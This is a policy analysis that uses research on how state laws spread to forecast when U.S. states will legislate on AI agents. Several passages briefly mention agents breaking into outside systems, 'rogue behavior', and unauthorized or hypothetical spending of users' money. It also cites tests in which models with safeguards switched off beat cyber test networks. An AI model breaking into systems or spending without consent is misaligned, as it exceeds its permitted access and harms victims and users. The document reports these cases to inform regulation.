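The evidence on transport safety comes from only four policies. Their average a was 0.09, but it fell to 0.02, the same as the general average, when Boushey left out helmet laws. Their average b was 1.26, somewhat higher than the general average. Road-safety laws without federal money behind them therefore do not seem to spread much faster than other laws.

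The estimation method also failed for a large number of policies, mainly those with a long gap between adoptions, and Boushey left them out. Several of the hazard laws have such gaps, including those on election deepfakes and data breaches.

### Imitation or a common push

Boushey did not publish estimates for texting bans, breach laws or deepfake laws, but the dates when states adopted them allow a rough test. If states mainly imitate each other, then as more states adopt a law, the share of the remaining states that adopt it each year should rise. The table shows that share from the year each rush began. The texting figures use the dates when bans took effect, and the others use the dates when laws passed.

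| Law | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting bans, from 2008 | 10% | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| Breach notices, from 2005 | 45% | 37% | 29% | 50% |
| Election deepfakes, from 2024 | 38% | 24% | 23% (to mid-June) | Not yet known |

The share for texting bans rose for three years, which is consistent with imitation, and then fell. For breach laws it did not rise steadily, even though the number of states with a law grew from 1 to 44. For election deepfake laws it fell. Breach laws after 2005 seem to fit a Bass model with an a of about 0.4 and a b near zero. That is a stronger outside push than Boushey found for any of the 81 policies, and it came without federal money.

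States may still have copied one another to some extent. The most eager states pass laws first, so the states that remain are more reluctant, and their reluctance could hide a growing influence from other states.

In the Bass model, a push that arrives late can also look like rapid imitation. The model holds a constant from the first adoption onward, but the ChoicePoint breach came more than two years after California passed its law. Fitting the model to the whole history, with its nearly flat start and steep rise, would probably give a tiny a and a large b, as in the Amber Alert estimate. A large b is therefore weak evidence that states copied each other unless something else supports it, such as shared wording in the laws.

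### Party control and the speed of adoption

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 policies that the 48 contiguous states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. Most came from a database that political scientists had compiled, and 53 came from economists' working papers. DellaVigna and Kim estimated the chance that each state without a given law would adopt it in each year.

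The average chance that a state without a given law would adopt it rose from 3 percent a year in the early decades to 5 percent in the most recent one. If the chance stayed constant, half the states would have a law after about 23 years at 3 percent, or 13.5 years at 5 percent. The hand-held phone ban took 22 years to reach half the states, so it was not unusually slow. By the dates in this record, states without the ban adopted it at a rate of about 2 percent a year until 2016 and about 8 percent a year after that. Breach laws, texting bans and election-deepfake laws were unusually fast, with rates of 20 to 50 percent in most years of their rapid spread.

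Laws now spread faster on average, but they are no more likely to reach most of the country within ten years. DellaVigna and Kim counted how many states had each law ten years after the first state passed it. Since 2000, more laws have reached 11 to 20 states by then and fewer have reached under ten, but the share reaching more than 20 has not changed.

Party politics may explain why. To measure its role, DellaVigna and Kim gave each state a score for each law, from −1 to +1. A score near +1 means that the states most similar to that state have adopted the law far more often than chance would predict. They calculated separate scores for similarity in geography, in population and economy, in presidential voting, and in which party controls the state government.

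| Kind of similarity | Weight in the 2010s | Yearly chance of adoption, if 5% at a score of 0 and the score rises to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same party in full control of the state | 0.64 | 9% |
| Similar presidential vote | 0.48 | 8% |
| Nearby states | 0.42 | 7% |
| Similar population and economy | 0.20 | 6% |

The weight for nearby states has hardly changed since the 1970s, when it was 0.36. The weight for states with similar voting was only 0.10 then. Party control was an inconsistent predictor before 2000, and it still predicts nothing for states with divided government, which do not follow one another.

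In 2026 Republicans fully control 23 states and Democrats 16, so neither party can pass a law in 25 states on its own. A law with support from only one party may spread quickly at first and then stop well short of that number. That is a real possibility for companion-chatbot laws, which half of the Democratic states but only about a sixth of the Republican states have passed.

DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how an imaginary law would spread from California. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West. Under 2010s patterns, it spread up the Pacific coast and through the Northeast, and became less likely to pass in nearby Utah and Arizona. Six of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws (California, Connecticut, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) fit the newer pattern well, but Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska do not.

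DellaVigna and Kim came closer to showing cause and effect by following states that moved from divided government to control by one party. In the last two decades, this change made a state more likely to pass laws associated with the governing party but had no effect on bipartisan laws. State policy on health hazards has also become more partisan. The parties divided over COVID-19 policies but had not divided over the vaccination laws that states had passed since 1980.

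Most of these results describe patterns and do not establish causes. Two states governed by the same party may adopt the same law because one copied the other or because the same lobbyist visited both. The data record whether a state adopted a law, but not the law's wording or whether the state later repealed it, and coverage of the most recent decade is limited.

Larger and richer states were no more likely to be the first to pass a law. California ranked first among innovators, but Florida and Texas were in the middle, and Connecticut, a small state, was near the top. Almost any state can therefore be the first to pass a new hazard law, although every law on frontier models so far comes from a populous state.

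### News coverage, complexity and federal money

Simple, popular policies spread fast because legislators expect them to help at the next election, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024). Its example is Amber Alerts, which all fifty states had within six years. It also describes organizations that send model bills to legislators across the country, such as the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, which helped spread "Stand Your Ground" laws on self-defense.

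Daniel Mallinson tested some of these ideas in *Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016), which gives each of 172 policies a speed score from 0 to 1. An earlier method classed a policy as fast if more than half of its adopters acted in the first third of the period. Under that rule, bottle-deposit laws were fast because ten of the eleven adopters had acted by 1986. Mallinson's score also counts the 39 states that never acted, and it ranks these laws slowest of all.

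Scores rose steadily for policies that began after 1965, which agrees with DellaVigna and Kim's finding that adoption has sped up. Mallinson also found that policies spread faster when federal financial incentives were available. In the main model, incentives shortened the time to adoption by about 40 percent.

That result seems to conflict with the poor record of the bonuses for the 0.08 percent limit and the grants for distracted-driving laws. But Mallinson recorded only whether an incentive existed, not its size. Some of the policies that spread fastest came with large sums. Every state in the data adopted old-age assistance, for example, within three years of the Social Security Act. The average effect of incentives is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a small grant with strict conditions.

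Policies spread faster when The New York Times gave more of its coverage to their general subject. When more people told pollsters that the subject was the country's most important problem, simple policies spread more slowly, but there was no clear effect on complex ones. Mallinson suggested that legislators may take more time over subjects the public cares about.

The measures of public attention are too broad to settle whether a focusing event speeds up a law. Coverage of a whole subject, such as crime, would barely change after the ChoicePoint breach or a case of deepfakes at one school. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (Menon and Mallinson, 2022) repeated the analysis with a larger database and confirmed that complexity shifts the effect of public attention in a negative direction, but the results differed substantially between the collections of laws that make up the database. The evidence on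 attention is therefore too inconsistent to use in a forecast.

Related laws may also spread faster together. Mallinson's data contained only one clear case, four health-insurance rules that first appeared in 1990. Of the 47 states that adopted at least one of the rules, 19 adopted all four in the same year. One group can't establish a general pattern, but the idea is relevant to AI because legislatures now often consider several AI bills in one session.

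Congress or the courts can also end the spread of a state law by making it national. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, examined 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national through a statute, court ruling or executive order. They trained statistical models to predict which policies would become national, using traits such as the policy's subject and the wealth of the first states to adopt it. The models were right in about 57 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for guessing that no policy would become national.

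The number of states that had already acted was also a poor predictor of action by Congress. It averaged about 25 but was spread almost evenly from 1 to 49. Congress could therefore act even though only twelve states have companion-chatbot laws and only three have frontier-model laws.

### Studies of AI bills

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) identified 181 AI bills in state legislatures from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. The bills' subjects ranged from facial recognition to economic development, so the study shows how states approached AI in general, not how they respond to a particular danger.

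States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers thought legislators might not want to promote a technology that voters associate with losing jobs. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to act, but that result was significant only at the 10 percent level. A state's chance of adopting an AI law did not depend significantly on whether its neighbors, or states with similar politics, had adopted one.

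These findings rest on very little data. The model had fifteen predictors and at most 27 laws. Inflation was a national figure with only one value per year, so its apparent effect could come from anything else that changed between those years.

The study's analysis of votes is stronger because it covers more than 1,700 individual votes. At first, Republicans and Democrats divided less over AI bills than over other bills. By 2022, the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, while support for bills on economic development did not clearly follow party lines.

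Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for the reasons in a survey of 129 state legislators and in case studies of laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They named four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who argues for it, and which older policy area it falls under. AI did not at first belong to an established policy area, so sponsors could present a bill as a matter of insurance, for example, and avoid a more divisive subject such as policing. They call this "subsystem shopping."

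The four triggers help explain the chatbot and frontier-model laws. Sponsors presented chatbot bills as child protection, which both parties support and which the White House promised to leave alone. SB 53 mainly asked companies to publish their safety practices, a milder rule than SB 1047's shutdown requirement. But only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and the case studies covered only bills that passed. Bills that failed might have used the same tactics.

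*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) analyzes 385 more recent bills, all on AI, to find which combinations of conditions go with many bills or few. States that introduced many tended to be Democratic-leaning with younger populations, or high-income with a Democratic governor. States that introduced few often leaned Republican or had older, poorer populations. Denford and colleagues concluded that some states fail to act because they lack the money and staff, and others because they oppose regulation.

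The distinction is useful, but the number of bills introduced is a poor measure of legislative speed. All fifty states introduced at least one of the 385 bills, and most bills never become law.

Neither barrier stopped sexual-deepfake laws, which 48 states have passed, including nearly all of the poor and conservative ones. These laws cost states little and often only extended an existing crime. The barriers probably matter more for laws that need a capable regulator, such as the frontier-model laws that three large Democratic states have passed.

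### Unstable estimates and laws that never spread

Studies of recent laws can give misleading results about why states acted. Mallinson and Jansa found that estimates were unstable with fewer than about 20 adoptions, and laws on chatbots and frontier models have not yet reached that number.

They also found that more data does not always settle the question. The influence of neighboring states was statistically significant at some stage for only 22 of their 83 policies. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, the result was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant as more states acted, lost significance at 40 and regained it by 48. Anti-hazing laws appeared to spread between politically similar states only when the data stopped at 16 to 19 adopters, and the pattern disappeared when later adopters were included.

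Something similar happened with medical marijuana. A 2018 study by Mallinson and a co-author found that the laws spread among politically similar states, but the effect disappeared when they updated the study. Mallinson and Jansa recommend reporting early results as findings about early adopters only, rather than waiting until a law has finished spreading.

Many studies do not test whether states influence each other. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research in a leading journal on state politics. Of the 79 relevant articles, 30 had no measure of one government's influence on another, so they can show which kinds of state adopt a law but not whether the law spreads from state to state.

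The review also describes research on repeals, which most databases omit. One study found that repeals spread more slowly than the original laws. Helmet laws are consistent with this, since 36 states passed them within about two years and 27 then took four years to drop or narrow them. Boushey's estimate covers the years up to 1985 but counts only adoptions, so helmet laws appear in it only as a rapid success.

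The most serious problem for forecasting is that researchers mostly study laws that spread. Suppose states introduce a hundred new kinds of law. Thirty reach half the states, after eight years on average, and the other seventy never reach ten states. A researcher who includes only laws with at least ten adopters will report that a law takes eight years on average to reach half the states. That is correct for the thirty, but a new kind of law has only a 30 percent chance of being one of them.

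Real studies have cutoffs of this kind. Boushey required at least ten adopters, and Mallinson and Jansa required 42. In their adoption model, DellaVigna and Kim left out policies with fewer than five adopters and those that spread over less than three years. The Health Care Compact, an agreement that four conservative states joined in response to the Affordable Care Act, would have fallen below all three minimums for adopters.

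The first table has the same bias, because it leaves out hazards on which no legislature acted. Three states have passed frontier-model laws, too few for inclusion in any of the three studies. If no other state passes one, future researchers may leave these laws out too, which would make AI laws seem to have spread faster than they did.

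## A forecast for laws on AI agents

The simplest way to forecast laws on AI agents is to assume a year in which the first state passes one, then add the time an earlier kind of law took to reach ten, twenty-five and forty-five states. The totals include only statutes written mainly to govern what agents do in outside systems or with their users' money and data.

### The start date

No state appears to have passed such a statute by December 2026. The first law came seven months after recognition for companion chatbots, under two years after for deepfakes and four years after for hand-held calls. Harm to outside systems was recognized in July 2026, so similar lags would put the first agent law between February 2027 and July 2030.

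The forecast starts from 2027 because all fifty legislatures meet that year. There is still no statute on AI agents, and a first one in 2027 is far from certain. In October 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) named agentic AI and algorithmic pricing as subjects starting to emerge for 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* that pricing did become a main subject of new bills, along with chatbots and health-related systems.

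California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy in court. If it counts as the first agent law, the forecast starts from 2025 and its earliest dates move two years earlier.

### Three patterns from the record

| | Texting bans | Hand-held bans | Political deepfake laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 2007 | 2001 | 2019 |
| Tenth state | 2009 (2 years) | 2012 (11 years) | 2024 (5 years) |
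| Twenty-fifth state | 2010 (3 years) | 2023 (22 years) | 2025 (6 years) |
| Forty-fifth state | 2015 (8 years) | Perhaps 2032 to 2041 (31 to 40 years) | Not reached (33 by July 2026) |

The tenth state ban on texting while driving came in the first half of 2009. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Number of States Banning Texting While Driving Doubles in '09* (2009) reports seven states with bans in December 2008 and 14 by the following June. Wisconsin became the twenty-fifth on May 5, 2010, according to UPI (2010). The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, counted it as the twenty-fourth, but the difference matters little because twelve states passed bans that year. Mississippi became the forty-fifth in March 2015 (Insurance Journal, 2015). In 2012, West Virginia became the tenth state to ban hand-held phone use while driving, according to Automotive Fleet.

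The date of the forty-fifth hand-held ban is an extrapolation. Counting Ohio, 33 states had a ban by April 2026, so twelve more would have to pass one to reach 45. At the recent pace of about two states a year, that would take about six years. If each remaining state has the recent 8 percent chance of passing a ban each year, it would take about fifteen years.

The political deepfake pattern also requires an assumption, because those laws are still spreading. If 23 percent of the remaining states adopted one each year, as in 2026, the forty-fifth state would do so around 2031. The forecast assumes that court rulings and party differences will hold the total between 25 and 35 states.

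Each range below comes from adding these intervals to the year of the first agent law, assumed to be 2027 for the early end and 2030 for the late end.

| If agent laws spread like | 10 states | 25 states | 45 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting bans | 2029–2032 | 2030–2033 | 2035–2038 |
| Political deepfake laws, with a stall | 2032–2035 | 2033–2036 | Not reached |
| Hand-held bans | 2038–2041 | 2049–2052 | 2058–2070 |

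### Changing the assumptions

The slower patterns include long quiet periods after the first statute. Companion-chatbot laws had no such period, and agent laws may not have one either. A second method leaves the quiet years out by giving every state without a law the same chance, p, of passing one each year. The time until n states have the law is then:

years = ln(49 / (50 − n)) / ln(1 / (1 − p))

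The 49 is the number of states left after the first one acts. If p is 23 percent and n is 25, the result is 0.673 / 0.261, or 2.6 years. If the first state acts in 2027, the twenty-fifth would act in about 2030.

| Yearly chance | Law with that rate | 10 states | 25 states | 45 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Average state law in the most recent decade | 2031 | 2040 | 2071 |
| 8% | Hand-held bans since 2016 | 2029 | 2035 | 2054 |
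| 23% | Companion-chatbot laws in 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 |

If states passed agent laws at the later rate for hand-held bans, half of them would have one by 2035 instead of 2049, so most of the delay in that scenario comes from the slow first fifteen years. The dates for forty-five states are probably too early in every row, because the last states are usually the most reluctant.

Odds for the three patterns can't be calculated from the record, so any estimate is a judgment. The hand-held pattern is the least likely because agent laws would mostly put duties on companies and would not lead to police stops. The texting pattern is less likely than it would otherwise be because state votes on AI bills have become more partisan and legislators have no agent statute to copy. Reasonable odds are 50 percent for the stall, 30 percent for the texting pattern and 20 percent for the hand-held pattern.

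If the first law passes in 2027, twenty-five states would have one by the end of 2033 under either the texting or the deepfake pattern. If it passes later, they would do so only under the texting pattern. With a 30 percent chance of the texting pattern, a 50 percent chance of the deepfake pattern, and an even chance of a first law in 2027, the probability of twenty-five states by the end of 2033 is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.5), or 55 percent. A one-in-four chance that Congress blocks state laws first would lower it to about 40 percent.

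### What would move agents from one pattern to another

A death or a large theft with identifiable victims would probably do the most to speed up laws on AI agents. Arizona's legislature resisted bills to ban phone use while driving for a decade, partly because Republican lawmakers feared creating a "nanny state," according to Insurance Journal's *Arizona Becomes 48th State with Cellphone-Driving Law* (2019). The legislature passed a ban after a distracted driver killed a police officer, relatives of other victims told their stories, and local governments had adopted their own rules.

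That death prompted only one state to act, while the ChoicePoint breach prompted many, since its victims lived across the country and California already had a statute to copy. Boushey similarly argues that sudden waves of adoption occur when the same event draws attention to a problem and to a ready solution. The break-ins of July 2026 drew attention only to a problem, and the known victims were mostly organizations. If an agent emptied thousands of customers' bank accounts in 2028, after one state had passed a law, the theft would probably lead to more statutes than it would in early 2027.

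Requiring reports of agent incidents would keep bringing new cases to light after the first one faded from the news, as breach notices did. Most legislatures will be in session when the White House's Super Intelligence Force reaches its first deadline in February 2027, but the reports it collects from companies will help legislators only if officials publish them.

The rule also has to be easy to copy. A requirement that an agent ask before spending money or deleting files is nearly as simple as a texting ban. A statute dividing liability among the agent's developer, the business that deploys it and its user would be much harder to draft and would probably spread more slowly.

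**Industry support.** Large developers have accepted light duties on frontier models, but agents divide companies differently. Amazon, which sued Perplexity over a browser that shopped on its site, would have reason to support a law requiring agents to obey a website's refusal. Startups that build agents on other companies' models have more to fear from lawsuits. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, argues that new chatbot laws invite bad-faith claims against small companies. Chinnu Parinandi, who led the study of early state AI bills, told Grossmann in *Making AI policy* (2025) that the small number of big AI companies should make coordination easy, and that if they all agreed, it would be hard to make them do something they opposed.

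Federal money could make adoption faster than in any of the three patterns, but Congress has offered none for laws on AI agents. DellaVigna and Kim describe how 26 states joined Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, in its first year, and 37 within two years. The federal government paid 50 to 83 percent of the cost, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. Money worked less well when the parties disagreed. After 2010 the government offered to pay the full initial cost of expanding Medicaid, but states still divided along party lines. Smaller sums sometimes help. In *National Group Praises Hawaii Cellphone Driving Law*, Hofschneider (2013) reports a Hawaii senator saying that the state's 2013 ban on using hand-held phones while driving protected its access to federal grants.

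Preemption would mainly change when the first state law takes effect. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in 2027 and it covered agents, the first state law could not take effect until 2030, at the late end of every range above. But predictions that differing state laws will force Congress to set one standard have a poor record. Pew Charitable Trusts' *24 states now ban texting while driving* (April 2010) suggested that differing state phone laws could increase pressure for a national standard, but there is still none for ordinary drivers.

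A split between the parties would limit how many states ever pass a law on AI agents. Before the November 2026 elections, Democrats fully controlled 16 states. If all of them passed one, along with the four Republican states that passed chatbot laws, the total would be only 20.

### Where the comparison fails

**One state's law can cover most of the country.** A developer that must make its agents ask Californians before spending their money will probably sell the same product everywhere, whereas a phone ban in California doesn't protect drivers in Georgia. Illinois's governor signed his state's frontier-model law as part of a push for states to create a national framework in place of federal rules (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). If agent laws work the same way, the most important date is when the first large state's law takes effect,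 perhaps 2028, and the date the twenty-fifth state adopts one matters little.

This argument applies to duties on developers. It is much weaker for rules on the businesses and people who run agents, because an Ohio business with no customers in California can ignore California's rules. It is also weaker for agents built on models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't control later versions and may be in another country.

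**Agents can improve between legislative sessions.** The UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that a model had beaten its small test network for the first time. In December it reported that two newer models had beaten its hardest test network. The hardest network had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show that an agent could do the same to a well-guarded company. Still, the improvement took eight months, less than the year between the starts of annual legislative sessions.

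Phones also developed beyond what the first statutes covered, but more slowly. If a 2027 statute on agents took as long to replace as Washington State's ban on texting while driving did, it would still be in force in 2037. A rule about results, such as a ban on purchases without the user's consent, should last longer than one that lists what agents can currently do.

**Victims may not know whom to blame.** After a car crash the driver is usually still at the scene, but an organization that finds an intruder in its computers may not learn that it was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. The developer, the business that deployed the agent and the user can also blame one another. California's legislature tried to settle one dispute of this kind in 2026 with AB 2575. Under the bill, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, developers of software that advises on diagnosis and treatment could not defend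 a lawsuit by pointing to a health worker's decision to follow or override the software's advice. If few victims can name a culprit, there will be few witnesses at hearings, which makes the slower patterns more likely.

**The first severe case may do too much damage for legislatures to wait and learn from it.** The "evidence dilemma" over frontier models applies to agents too. If an agent shut down a power grid or a hospital network, legislatures would probably pass laws within one session, but the damage would already have happened. A short half-adoption time after such an event would therefore be a poor measure of success.

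### Courts, regulators, insurers and existing law

One reply to these worries is that general law applies to agents from the first day. The Future of Privacy Forum found that some state AI laws clarify or adjust existing liability rules instead of creating new ones. Other institutions have also acted on AI without waiting for an agent statute.

| Institution | Action | Time taken | Result so far |
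|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Found Amazon likely to win its case over Perplexity's shopping agent | 4 months from filing | Perplexity appealed |
| Federal court | Heard Garcia's suit against Character.AI | 15 months from filing to settlement | No precedent |
| State attorneys general | Eight states sued OpenAI together | 14 months after the first wrongful-death suit against it | No ruling |
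| FTC | Opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | The same summer as the first disclosed break-ins | No public findings |
| White House | Told AI companies to report rogue behavior | The same month as news of the visa applications | No statutory penalty |

These institutions start quickly, and all of them began work on AI incidents before any state had an agent law, but they are slower to produce a rule that other companies must follow. Settlements end cases without creating a precedent, and an investigation can last longer than a legislative session. ChoicePoint took eleven months to settle with federal regulators after its 2005 breach, and 22 states passed breach laws that year. New statutes can therefore be as quick as the alternatives when legislators have a text to copy.

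A statute can also set penalties in advance. The Associated Press reported that New York's new law on chatbots and children lets a court order a company to shut down a chatbot and destroy data. The AP also reported that governors acknowledge Congress has more power over AI threats than they do.

There is little evidence that insurers are ahead of legislatures. They could refuse to cover losses caused by agents, or charge less to businesses that restrict what their agents may do. But *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) advises underwriters to watch pending state bills, after laws passed in 2025 gave people new rights to sue over AI. This suggests that insurers are responding to new laws more than replacing them.

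Statutes on other subjects may apply to agents before any statute written specifically for them. On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed worker protections. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind in the nation. If legislatures keep regulating AI by subject, in employment, health care and advertising, the number of agent statutes could stay near zero while agents become subject to many rules. The forecast would then be wrong about the number of agent statutes, even though legislatures had acted.

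### The pacing problem

No one appears to have published a forecast of when states will pass laws on AI agents, but there is a long-running debate about whether law can keep up with technology at all. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with two colleagues. He argued that most laws are written as if a technology will stay as it is, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower at adjusting. He has favored "soft law," such as voluntary standards or Singapore's framework for AI agents, which can change without a vote.

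The history of texting bans supports Marchant's point about laws that assume a fixed technology. The record offers less support for his claim that institutions are slowing down, at least for state legislatures, which now adopt new laws faster than they did in the 1950s.

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that it is useful to picture law and technology as being in a race. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) distinguishes four problems that new technology can cause: conduct that no rule covers, uncertainty about how a rule applies, rules that now cover too much or too little, and rules that have lost their purpose. This fits AI agents well, since unreported break-ins, unauthorized purchases and the limits of credit-card protection each expose a different gap in the law. A legislature could close one of these gaps without passing a general law on agents.

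Parinandi thinks AI technology is well ahead of policy but that policymakers may catch up, as he says they did with renewable energy after it grew rapidly about 25 years ago. In August 2025 he said that states were not yet passing copies of one another's AI laws and predicted more copying in the years ahead. Less than a year later, Illinois took most of its frontier-model definitions word for word from California.

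Lawmakers took longer to catch up with phones. When Wisconsin's governor, Jim Doyle, signed the state's ban on texting while driving in 2010, he called it "a law that has us catch up with technology," according to The Badger Herald. A senator said the bill had taken three years to pass.
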